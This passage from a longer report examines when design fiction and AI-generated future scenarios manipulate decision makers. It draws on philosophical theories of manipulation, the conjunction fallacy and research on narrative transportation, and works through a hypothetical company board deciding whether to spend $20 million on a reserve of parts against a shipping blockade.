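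Even so, the reviewers' comments suggested that they had not fully grasped this, and some researchers at the conference reacted similarly. The publisher's digital library automatically filed the paper under robotics. Lindley and Coulton (2016) nevertheless defend fictional research papers in *Pushing the limits of design fiction*, provided researchers use them tactfully and carefully.

It is hard to judge how badly the paper fooled the reviewers, because the account comes from the people who wrote the paper. *Peer review and design fiction* originally quoted reviewers' comments on papers of this kind, but its authors blacked them out at the request of the conference body's executive committee.

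Coulton and colleagues blame the familiar format. The paper looked like the many research papers the reviewers had read, so they read it as research. Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds* had a similar effect in 1938. The broadcast included four announcements that it was fiction, but some listeners still believed the simulated news bulletins, though historians dispute how many. By contrast, viewers are unlikely to misread Superflux's film *Uninvited Guests*, in which an old man's children monitor him through a fork and a walking stick, because the designers made the gadgets out of fluorescent plastic. A mock memo in a company's own template is much more like the drone paper than the film.

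The Lancaster team concludes that design fiction tends towards deception, partly because they define it as something untrue that tries not to look untrue. By that standard, every realistic novel is suspect. Deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, and Lindley and Coulton did label their paper as fiction, though not very prominently. But they chose to put the full admission at the end, and presumably expected some readers to believe in the drones until they reached it.

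In an older case, the deception was clearly deliberate. In 2002 two design students, Auger and Loizeau, exhibited a telephone implant for a tooth at London's Science Museum, with a film in the style of a company advertisement. One reporter lost interest on learning that the implant was only an idea meant to start a conversation. To get more publicity, the students told the next reporter that they hoped to build a prototype and might have it available within a year. The story spread worldwide, and *Time* magazine named the tooth one of the best inventions of 2002.

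### A dating device and a line drawn at Kickstarter

Coulton and colleagues faced the same temptation with their project, an imaginary software kit for detecting empathy. One product in the project's fictional world was a phone attachment named after the machine that identifies androids in the film *Blade Runner*. How We Get To Next's *Why Designers Are Making Real Versions of Imaginary Objects* describes it as a device that measures heart rate and pupil dilation to tell users whether a date really finds them attractive.

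The team considered tying everything together with a fake page on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money for products that do not exist yet, but rejected this as deliberately deceitful. Instead they posted videos on social media, including one in the style of a Kickstarter pitch, without indicating that the work was fiction. The videos drew more than 1,000 views, a press enquiry and an email from a filmmaker who wanted to follow the project. Coulton and colleagues replied with the truth, but say it took considerable effort to convince the filmmaker that they did not intend to build the machine.

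The two plans did differ, because a Kickstarter page would have looked like a request for strangers' money. But the videos could produce the same false belief, and the team chose to leave off the label that might have prevented it. On the hidden-influence account, such a deliberate omission counts as much as a lie. The better defence is that little was at stake and that the team corrected the mistake as soon as the filmmaker wrote. Neither point would help a sponsor who showed an unlabelled film to a board about to spend $10 million.

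### Agreeing to believe

Most design fiction relies on people suspending disbelief, which is different from fooling them. Coulton and colleagues explain the difference with the historian Johan Huizinga's idea of a magic circle, a place set apart for a performance. Theatregoers may weep at a death on stage, but they don't call an ambulance, because they have only agreed to treat the death as real for the evening. They can stop at any moment to wonder whether the plot makes sense. Someone who mistakes the play for a real emergency has made no such agreement and doesn't know there is a plot to question.

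Telling readers that a story is fictional need not spoil it. *Interview with the Future*, by the sustainability consultancy BSR, is an interview with Lorna León, an executive at a maker of satellite parts in 2030. The introduction says that she is fictional and her company imaginary. In another paper on the drone and empathy projects, Coulton, Lindley and colleagues call for genre conventions in design fiction. These would presumably help audiences recognise the form without a notice each time, as they do with a play.

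This kind of consent covers only what people knew when they gave it. A director who agrees to imagine a blockade hasn't agreed to let a hidden supplier choose which blockade. The consent also doesn't extend to people who see the material later. In 2016 people at Google shared an internal film, *The Selfish Ledger*, about using huge amounts of personal data to guide people's lives, sometimes towards the company's values. When The Verge, a technology news site, uncovered it in 2018, a spokesperson said it was a provocation, meant to be disturbing and unrelated to real projects. Employees may well have understood that at the time, but outsiders saw the film before they heard the explanation. A workshop's mock press release could similarly reach a company's other offices before any explanation did.

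### A guilt trip with nothing hidden

Some of the most familiar kinds of manipulation are done openly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he tries to make her feel guilty by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Mike has hidden neither his aim nor his method, yet many people would say he manipulated her. A sponsor could do the same to a board with a film in which laid-off workers address the directors by name and ask why they voted no.

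Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are not manipulation at all. They argue that if Janice could not resist the guilt, Mike coerced her, and if she could, the choice was hers, even though she acted on a bad reason. This reply seems to overlook the cases in between. Guilt can make it much harder for Janice to go to New York without making it impossible, and most people would call that manipulation.

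The companion paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) suggests that people who guilt-trip others openly are usually trying to hide it and failing. That may be true of many parents, but it doesn't fit Mike, who thinks Janice ought to feel guilty and makes no secret of it. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intention is obvious.

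The defenders do better to say that an open guilt trip can be wrong without being manipulative. Susser and colleagues reason this way about Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the driver has decided whether to continue. They don't think it is obviously manipulative, since drivers can see it happening, but they allow that it may be objectionable for other reasons. This preserves the definition, but a board that asked only whether anyone had hidden anything would need a separate rule against bullying.

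Klenk also objects that the definition makes too much depend on the target. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, then under the definition no manipulation took place. Klenk worries that governments would then prefer educating the public to restraining those who try to influence it. This is a fair objection to the definition. But when Susser and colleagues discuss practices, they ask whether someone tried to conceal an influence, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. By that test, a sponsor who hides a payment has done wrong even if a director finds the invoice.

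### A secret that harms nobody

A surprise party poses the opposite problem for this view. A friend invites a woman to a quiet dinner for two, and forty people are waiting at the restaurant. Her friends have deliberately given her a false belief to steer what she does. By Susser and colleagues' account, they have also exploited a weakness, her lack of information. Yet hardly anyone would say that they wronged her.

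A possible reply comes from the companion paper, where Susser and colleagues say that manipulation always does some harm but that a greater benefit may justify it, as when a cafeteria puts the healthy food at eye level. This reply is consistent but strained when applied to the party, because the guest is unlikely to feel that she was slightly harmed and that the celebration made up for it.

It seems more natural to say that the secret was harmless because it ended before she had to decide anything important, and she would probably have agreed to it if her friends could have asked. Computing researchers reason similarly when a hidden person supplies answers that volunteers think come from a machine. Coulton and colleagues note that the field accepts this because the risk is usually negligible and the researchers eventually admit the deception.

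A workshop can use surprise on the same terms. The facilitator may keep the ending of a scenario secret, or open the morning with a mock news bulletin, as long as everyone learns the truth in time to question it before they vote.

### Which facts would decide the blockade case

The manufacturer's executives presumably knew that the blockade was invented, since the story was based on their company's own supply-chain scenarios. The use of AI would matter only if they mistook details it added, such as the week in which stocks ran out, for their planners' calculations. So whether they were manipulated depends mainly on who wanted the story and how that person chose it.

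Suppose the head of procurement commissioned the story. She tells the executives that she favours local suppliers and asked for the most alarming version the model could write. They can discount the story accordingly, and she has manipulated nobody. Now suppose she tests several imagined disasters on colleagues, keeps the one that affects them most and presents it as the strategy team's neutral work. The text could be identical, but she has manipulated the executives. If a local supplier had secretly paid her to do it, the case would closely resemble the one about the alcohol lobby.

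Her intention matters too. If she forgot to mention the other drafts, she was careless rather than manipulative, though the executives would be just as badly informed and the overseas workers would lose just as many orders.

Susser and colleagues hold that people can be manipulated even when they choose what they would have chosen anyway, because the wrong lies in interfering with how they decide. A critic could therefore condemn a hidden sponsor even if the investment paid off, and would not need a comparison group to show whether the story changed the executives' vote.

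On this view, whether the head of procurement manipulated the executives also does not depend on how frightened they were. If she disclosed everything, she did not manipulate them, even if the story left them unable to think about anything except empty docks.

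## The view that manipulation begins when reasoning is impaired

Executives who can think only about empty docks cannot properly compare the risk of a blockade with that of a fire at their own plant or a fall in demand. Many people would say that the head of procurement manipulated them, even if she disclosed everything, because her story impaired their judgement. That impairment is surprisingly hard to define.

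One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary manipulation seldom does this. The target of a guilt trip, for example, may think about it at length. A looser suggestion is that any non-rational influence on a decision is manipulation, but then wearing a suit to a job interview and asking a bully to imagine being the victim would both count. If we allow that some emotional appeals are rational, we still need a way to tell which ones.

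### What counts as damage

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. A film about a blockade could contain no false statement and still manipulate a company director, if its maker set out to fix her attention on a drowning sailor when the question was how long the company's stocks would last.

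Nagging and peer pressure are harder to explain this way, because the target may see everything clearly and still give in. In a 2025 book, Noggle accounts for them by widening the idea to mistakes of any kind. Suppose a director thinks an investment is unwise but votes for it to stop the head of procurement sulking. Acting against his own better judgement is also a mistake, and she got her way by causing it. Giving in to pressure is not always a mistake, since a director may reasonably accept a small bad investment in exchange for a peaceful month. The Stanford Encyclopedia also raises the worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation, which seems worse than having made a mistake.

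In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage or appeal to someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who recommended a restaurant in a cheerful voice. The word makes the definition vague, but Sunstein wants manipulation to be a matter of degree. He draws on psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, calculating thinking, and says that manipulators often target the first to bypass the second.

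Sunstein's opening example involves executives. In the television series *Mad Men*, the advertising man Don Draper pitches Kodak a campaign for its new slide projector. He shows slides of his own once-happy family, talks about nostalgia and names the machine the Carousel, and the clients cancel their meetings with rival agencies. Sunstein treats this as a mild, fairly benign form of manipulation. The clients were buying an emotional advertisement, so their own emotional response was good evidence that it would work on customers. But a company director's fear while watching a film about a blockade is much weaker evidence about the risk to shipping.

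In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein lists stirring emotions along with hiding crucial information as ways to stop people deliberating. In another recent article, in The Guardian, he imagines a manipulator who sells a useless health product by appealing to emotion, without telling a lie. He clearly disagrees on one point with the view that manipulation begins with concealment. In the 2015 article, he argues that a person's consent can justify manipulating them but that being transparent about it cannot.

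Michael Klenk argues that manipulation depends on how the influencer chose the method. In his view, someone manipulates a person by trying to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for it. Suppose a head of procurement is convinced that the board has excellent reasons to invest. If she picks a film only because films win votes, she still manipulates the directors, since she would have used it even if it had shown them none of those reasons.

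Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care. He also discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because those work best on them. Klenk is inclined to call even this manipulation, and his definition would also cover much ordinary selling. He accepts that because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. This report uses "manipulation" only for influence that wrongs its target, so failing Klenk's test is a reason to look harder at a sponsor but does not prove manipulation.

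### A frightened sponsor who means it

The three accounts lead to different verdicts when the sponsor is sincere. Suppose the company's planners put the chance of a long blockade at 13%, but the head of procurement believes it is 40%. She is frightened, and she shows the directors an alarming film to make them equally frightened. She tells them who made it, why, and what she hopes they will do.

By Noggle's 1996 standard she has not manipulated anyone, because she thinks the fear suits the danger. Similarly, someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not lying. Mike, the father who made his daughter feel guilty about going to New York, would not count as a manipulator either, since he believed that she ought to feel guilty. But a sponsor who thinks the danger is trivial and frightens the board anyway has manipulated it, even if the blockade turns out to be likely. Noggle's 2025 account,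 on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, is harder to apply here, because the film caused a mistake but she wasn't trying to cause one.

Sunstein would judge her by whether she in fact engaged the directors' ability to deliberate, not by her sincerity. She probably manipulated them if she asked for a show of hands as the lights came up, but probably didn't if she showed the same film on Monday, handed out the planners' figures and held the vote on Thursday. Sunstein also requires an intentional effort to influence people, which she made in both cases.

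Klenk would want to know why she chose a film. If she thought the directors could not grasp from a table what the ninth month of a blockade does to a workforce, she was trying to show them a reason and did not manipulate them, even if they overreacted. If she would have shown them anything that got the vote, she manipulated them. Sincere people are probably more prone to this than they realise, because someone who is sure of a conclusion can easily stop caring how others reach it. Klenk also counts Mike as a manipulator, but does not work through the case, and the verdict is open to question. Mike did show Janice a reason, that her parents would worry, but repeating it on Sunday added only pressure.

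Noggle's and Klenk's accounts are more useful for deciding whether to blame the head of procurement, because that depends on what she believed and why she chose the film. But her good intentions do not help the workers and customers who bear the consequences. For them, Sunstein's question of whether the directors' reasoning was impaired matters more, because directors who vote in a panic judge equally badly whether or not the person who frightened them was also frightened.

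### Fear can be too small as well as too large

Fearing a blockade is partly judging that it is dangerous, and that judgement can be accurate or inaccurate, so emotion is not the opposite of reason. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish emotions of the wrong kind, such as fear of a harmless spider, from emotions of the wrong strength, such as excessive fear of a real danger.

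Fear can also be too weak, as when an executive reads that the company may not survive the winter and feels nothing. So a dull report can be manipulative too. Suppose the finance director opposes the investment and buries the blockade in an appendix, hoping nobody will worry about it. He has tried to make the directors notice the blockade less and fear it less than they should, which on Noggle's account is manipulation just as much as an exaggerated film would be.

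D'Arms and Jacobson also insist that an emotion can be useful without fitting its object. Terror might get a complacent board to act, and the company might benefit, but that would not show that the danger warranted terror.

Sunstein gives an example of a true warning that causes too much fear. Officials tell people that unless they change some habit, their risk of dying from heart disease will triple. The risk would go from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He thinks that officials who choose the first description are mildly manipulating people, though the manipulation might be justified if it saved enough lives.

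How much fear is warranted also depends on whose risk it is. Hardly anyone should worry about a 2 in 100,000 increase in their own risk of dying. But across the 2.8 million people Unum insures, the same increase would mean 56 more deaths, which its executives ought to take seriously. A description that misleads people about their own risk may mislead a decision maker much less, because the decision maker is responsible for the total.

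Nobody can say exactly how frightened a director should be of a 13% chance of losing $100 million, because there is no standard way to match an amount of fear to an amount of money. The idea of fitting emotion is useful for identifying a board that is frantic about a trivial risk or indifferent to a ruinous one, but it won't settle a close decision.

### An audience that can answer back

Political theorists approach the same problem through rhetoric, which some of them defend. Aristotle compared stirring up a judge's anger to warping a ruler before using it, yet he also wrote at length about how speakers arouse emotions. He observed that fear makes people deliberate if they still have some hope of escape. Two frightening films may therefore have quite different effects if one ends with the factory closed forever and the other ends with the directors' choice still open.

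In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), the political theorist Bryan Garsten argues against the distrust of rhetoric that he finds in Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant. A persuasive speaker has to start from what listeners already believe and feel, and the listeners change their own minds. Done well, this draws on their judgement and strengthens it. Garsten acknowledges that a speaker can also manipulate an audience or pander to it. Pandering gets less attention in discussions of frightening films, but a strategy team can easily pander to a board by showing it the catastrophe it already expects.

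Simone Chambers, in *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* (2009), contrasts rhetoric that makes people think with rhetoric that mainly seeks their support. She does not object to passion, but she worries more about one-way speech, in which the audience cannot reply and the speaker has no reason to prepare for a reply. A sponsor who expects the finance director to ask about the ship numbers will be more careful with them.

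In the staged futures in Hawaii, visitors could question the candidates in the growth room but faced guards and a propaganda film in the collapse room. The collapse room was harmless because it was theatre and a discussion followed, and it was probably more memorable. If a board had seen only the guards and the film before voting, it would have had much less chance to exercise its judgement.

Garsten and Chambers mainly discuss democratic politics, where citizens who are misled by a speech can vote differently next time, but a board can usually spend its $20 million only once. Many of the people with the best objections, such as workers at the overseas suppliers, are not in the meeting. Even directors who can question everything may miss one important error, because a detailed story can make an event seem more likely without giving them anything to object to.

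### Why a detailed story seems more likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a common error they called the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things happening together to be more likely than one of them happening. The combination can never be more likely, because every case of both is also a case of the one. In their best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. In one version, 85% of the students who answered thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

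Another of their experiments is closer to scenario planning. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by giving it a cause, even though it excluded every other way the break could have happened.

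Tversky and Kahneman noted that each plausible detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true. They quoted a character from *The Mikado* who adds details to give "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". Candy acknowledges that staged futures have the same problem.

Some critics reply that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and so misunderstand the question, not the odds. That may explain part of the Linda result, but not much of the Istanbul one, where nobody saw the two versions together. The wording of the question does make a difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group,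 only 25% made this error.

Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine watching Jimmy Carter win and others Gerald Ford. Afterwards, people thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported a field experiment with householders in Arizona. Some heard about the benefits of cable television, and others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

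The Arizona experiment can't show whether imagination distorted the householders' judgement or improved it. They may have got carried away, or they may have learned something true about how much they would like having more channels by picturing an evening at home with them, as the designers of experiential futures would expect.

A 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues gives better evidence of distortion. Students were told about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some imagined having symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and thought they were more likely to catch it. Others tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, and thought they were less likely to. But how easily someone can picture a headache is no evidence of whether they will catch the disease. These studies were small, and the participants were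 mostly students who did the imagining themselves instead of watching a film, so we don't know how large the effect would be on a board. Still, if people sometimes judge an event less likely because it is hard to picture, a generated video would presumably remove that difficulty.

### A $20 million decision

In another example with invented figures, separate from the local sourcing decision, the manufacturer can spend $20 million on a reserve of parts. It would need the parts only if a dispute closed the main shipping route, the closure lasted more than three months, the other routes filled up, and the company then ran out of stock before normal deliveries resumed. The planners give each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

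Each step is more likely than not, so the story sounds plausible. The chance that all four steps happen is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. The planners think a crisis would cost the company $100 million and that the reserve would prevent 80% of the loss. The expected benefit is 13% of $80 million, or about $10 million. That is half the price, so the board should decline.

Now the directors watch a film, and afterwards the blockade feels 40% likely to them. The expected benefit seems to be $32 million, so they invest. If the film contained no evidence about shipping, they have made the wrong decision.

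A different film follows one shift manager through the ninth month. It shows customers who found other suppliers in the spring and did not come back, and the directors realise that the planners had counted only the sales lost during the blockade. The finance department checks and finds that the true loss would be $200 million. The chance is still 13%, but the expected benefit is now about $21 million, slightly more than the price. This film also changes the decision, and the directors are right to change it.

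| What the directors believe | Chance | Loss | Expected benefit | Decision at $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planners' original figures | 13% | $100 million | $10 million | Decline |
| A film has inflated the chance | 40% | $100 million | $32 million | Invest, wrongly |
| A film has revealed the true loss | 13% | $200 million | $21 million | Invest, rightly |
| A film has done both | 40% | $200 million | $64 million | Invest, but would overpay |

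Both films led to the same vote and might have shaken a director equally, but they differed in which number they changed and whether anything in them justified the change. Opposing all emotional films would have kept the board from discovering $100 million of losses, while welcoming them all would have let it waste $20 million.

The last row is probably the most realistic, because a vivid film that reveals a cost will often make the event seem likelier too. These directors are right to invest at $20 million, but they would also have paid $50 million, more than twice what the reserve is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that people can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and that a manipulator may intend this. In this example, the wrong reason would lead the directors to overpay if the seller raised the price above what the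 reserve is worth.

Investing is the correct decision, but only narrowly. If the chance of each step were 59% instead of 60%, the expected benefit would fall to about $19 million and the board should decline. No planner can tell 59% from 60%, so in practice the directors would have to ask how much uncertainty they could accept. If losing $200 million would bankrupt the company, they might reasonably pay more than the expected benefit, as people do when they insure a house.

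The table also counts only the company's own money. Suppose a film makes the directors think about what buying less from abroad would do to the workers there, and they decline an investment that would have paid off. The table would class this as an error, but the directors may have noticed a moral reason that the planners left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related objection that theories of this kind do not always specify which sorts of reasons, such as prudential or moral ones, a manipulator interferes with.

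### No neutral way to describe a blockade

Defenders of nudging point out that every choice is framed in some way. A surgeon can say that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to put one first. Practitioners of experiential futures argue similarly that a dry report favours carrying on as before. If every presentation pushes people one way or another, it may seem arbitrary to say that one of them impairs reasoning.

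The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway train to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but Jones sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a sponsor has to frame the blockade somehow, but she is still responsible for choosing a frame because it will mislead.

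The subway case shows that the lack of a neutral presentation is no excuse, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a misleading one. The directors can often do that by checking their own beliefs against each other. For the whole chain to have a 40% chance, each of the four steps must have a chance of about 80%. A director who still gives each step 60% but feels that the blockade is a 40% risk has contradicted herself, and she can discover this without a neutral film for comparison. If she now thinks a closure would last longer, she should be able to say what in the film persuaded her.

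This check is less useful when nobody can assign probabilities to the steps, which the Oxford scenario planners believe is true under deep uncertainty. The directors can still ask which step the film gave them a reason to consider more likely. If they can't name one, the film has probably affected only their imagination.

### Judging from outside

A frightened director and a well-informed one may vote the same way, and an outsider can't tell which is which or why the sponsor chose the film. Klenk concedes that his test needs more work before anyone can apply it reliably. Counting a sponsor's tactics would not solve this problem, since Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that how often an AI model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

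With an AI-generated future, though, the prompts often provide a written record of what the sponsor was trying to get. Fazer's planners asked for a more captivating description, which on its own looks like indifference to reasons. But they also asked for arguments against the scenario, which they probably would not have done if they had cared only about the effect on their executives. If a sponsor wrote forty prompts that all asked for something more upsetting, the record would suggest such indifference more strongly.

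The directors can also provide evidence by writing down their estimates of the four steps and the loss before and after the film. If their estimate of the loss has doubled and they can point to the customers who never came back, they have learned something. If only their estimate of the overall chance has risen, they have reason to distrust the increase. Neither result would be conclusive, because people are good at inventing reasons for what they already feel, and a director who has just written down 60% four times may be more careful than usual.

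The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who in 2025 published a rival to Noggle's book, thinks that no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026. Cohen may be right, but a board rarely needs such a line. If the directors' estimates have jumped and nobody can explain why, the board can postpone the vote until the following week.

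## Does absorption in a story make people less critical?

A board that delays its vote for a week assumes that the film has influenced the directors and that this influence will weaken within days. Psychologists have studied absorption in stories since the 1990s, mostly by giving short stories to students. If absorbed people stop noticing mistakes, even a fully disclosed film can impair reasoning. If they instead follow the material more closely and remember more of it, that supports the practitioners who want leaders to feel a future.

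### The reader as traveller

In a 1993 book, the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes far enough that parts of home are out of reach, and who comes back somewhat changed. The things out of reach include facts the reader knows. For example, a director absorbed in watching a film about a blockade might not think of the second port up the coast, even if she drives past it every week.

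In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Ohio State University psychologists Green and Brock (2000) turned the metaphor of being transported by a story into something they could measure. They defined narrative transportation as absorption in a story, combining attention, feeling and mental imagery. They contrasted it with carefully weighing arguments, in which people test each claim against what they already know. An absorbed reader's thoughts all focus on the story. They argued that disbelieving something takes effort, which absorbed readers are less willing or less able to make.

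Researchers measure transportation, or absorption in a story, by having readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. One statement is "The narrative affected me emotionally". Agreeing with another, "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", lowers the score. Four more concern how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or places. None of the 15 is about whether the reader doubted anything, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that someone read uncritically.

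### A murder at the mall

For their first three experiments, Green and Brock used a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death while she is at a shopping mall with her older sister. They adapted it from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. When they replaced the murder with a clown blowing bubbles, the average transportation score fell from 74 to 62.

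In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read the murder story and then answered questions about matters it only implied, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. The more absorbed half of the readers thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did. They also favoured restricting patients more strongly, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Green and Brock combined their first three experiments, the more absorbed readers agreed more with the story on every belief measured.

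One murder is almost no evidence about how often murders happen, and a board that came to think blockades were common after watching one would be making the same mistake. But these comparisons can't show that absorption caused the mistake, because nobody assigned the students to be absorbed. People who already worried about stabbings might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock recorded another 50 students' beliefs weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. That makes prior worry a less likely explanation, but some other difference between the students could still account for the result.

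Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was a report from an Ohio newspaper and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not affect absorption and had little consistent effect on beliefs. But about a third of the readers in each of these experiments could not say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true. In a fourth experiment, students had to mark the story as "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading it. Nearly all of them remembered the label, but it still had no detectable effect.

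### What the readers circled

The second experiment included the most direct test of criticism. After finishing the story, 69 students reread it and circled anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. Green and Brock called these passages Pinocchios. The more absorbed half circled an average of about 4 passages, while the less absorbed half circled between 10 and 11. Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking circled no more than those who didn't.

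The difference is large, but it could run the other way. A reader who trips over an implausible detail will probably drop out of the story, in which case doubt reduces absorption. Green and Brock had tried to control absorption by telling some students to imagine they were Katie's sister and others to hunt for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. These instructions had little effect on absorption and no detectable effect on the circling. Several of the word-hunters remarked that they had got caught up in the story and been unable to do the task. (A chairman who tells directors to watch a gripping film critically may have the same trouble.)

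Another problem is that the story was largely true and may have contained hardly any real false notes. If so, a student who circled ten passages was probably making more mistakes than one who circled four. The number of circles measures how suspicious students were, and the study would have needed planted errors to measure how well they could spot false notes.

*Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015), a study of errors in stories by Lisa Fazio and two colleagues, begins with two opposite predictions. Absorbed readers may lose touch with what they know and so miss mistakes, or they may concentrate on the plot and fail to take in stray facts, including false ones. Green and Appel's review of the field, *Narrative Transportation* (2024), reports that absorption was unrelated to whether readers picked up the false facts. Readers gave more wrong answers after seeing false facts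 in a list than after reading them in a story.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that stories stop people from thinking critically. Green and Appel suggest that absorption matters more for what a story's events imply than for statements made in it. If so, a wrong figure for weekly ship arrivals might do no more harm in a film than in a spreadsheet. The film's implication that blockades are the sort of thing that happens would be more worrying, and a fact-checker would find no false statement to correct.

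In a 2012 experiment that Green and Appel describe, though, the communication researcher Michael Dahlstrom found that readers were more inclined to believe a claim if it caused something later in the plot. The difference lasted two weeks and didn't depend on how absorbed the readers were. If a made-up insurance rule empties the docks in the ninth month, the finance director should check that rule first.

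### A boy and a dog on the ice

Green and Brock's fourth experiment is important evidence about cause and effect because it succeeded in changing how absorbed people were. It used a milder story, in which a starving boy and his dog drift on an ice floe. The boy makes a knife but can't bring himself to use it on the dog. He throws it away, and a pilot sees the sun glinting on the blade.

Students who read the story normally averaged 64 on the transportation scale, compared with 59 for those who hunted for difficult words as they read. On a seven-point measure of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers scored 4.86, those hunting for words scored 4.65, and students who had read an unrelated story or none scored 4.50. The 0.21-point gap between the two ways of reading is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. Researchers usually call 0.2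 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium.

Interfering with absorption therefore weakened the story's influence. But looking for difficult words also takes attention away from the content. The students who did this made slightly more mistakes on a short test of what had happened, and when Green and Brock adjusted for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when they adjusted instead for another measure of understanding, the number of story elements students mentioned in their own notes. They published no counts of false notes for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the normal readers had become less critical or had taken in more of the story.

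Later researchers have had similar trouble. According to Green and Appel, instructions and distracting tasks, such as counting digits at the bottom of a screen, can make people less absorbed, but nobody has managed to make them more absorbed by telling them to be. Other people's opinions work better. Viewers became more absorbed after reading good reviews, and when a fellow viewer, secretly working for the researchers, showed enthusiasm. A head of procurement who introduces a film by saying how much it moved the chief executive may therefore make the audience more absorbed in it.

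Expertise doesn't obviously help either. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. Those who knew something about fraternities, or had gay friends or relatives, were more absorbed. A director who used to run a port might similarly find a film about a blockade more gripping than her colleagues do, though she would probably become less absorbed if it got details such as the cranes wrong.

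### Why stories might persuade

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most important claim here is that stories reduce counterarguing, the objections people raise while taking in a message. A 2020 analysis by Ratcliff and Sun, summarised by Green and Appel, pooled studies of several kinds of resistance, including counterarguing, anger and feeling pushed around. People resisted stories less than other messages, even when the persuasive purpose was obvious. This is fairly good evidence that people object less to stories, but weaker evidence that stories damage their ability to object, since a story often makes fewer explicit claims to argue with. People also argue with the characters, particularly ones who behave badly, while accepting the story as a whole.

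Krause and Rucker, also in 2020, came closer to testing reasoning itself. They found that people processed arguments less when the arguments were put in a story. Stories therefore tended to help when the arguments were weak, while plain facts could work better when they were strong. If this holds in boardrooms, a head of procurement might do better to present strong evidence in a table and weak evidence in a film, so directors who are shown a film have a reason to ask why. The finding may not apply to films that contain no explicit arguments, and Green and Appel say that many stories contain none.

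Tchernev and colleagues (2023) had people report their attention continuously during a story, and the more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. The idea that absorbed people lose contact with the real world therefore looks too strong. A director gripped by the film could also be thinking about her own warehouse. Those thoughts might be objections, or they might be memories that make the film more convincing.

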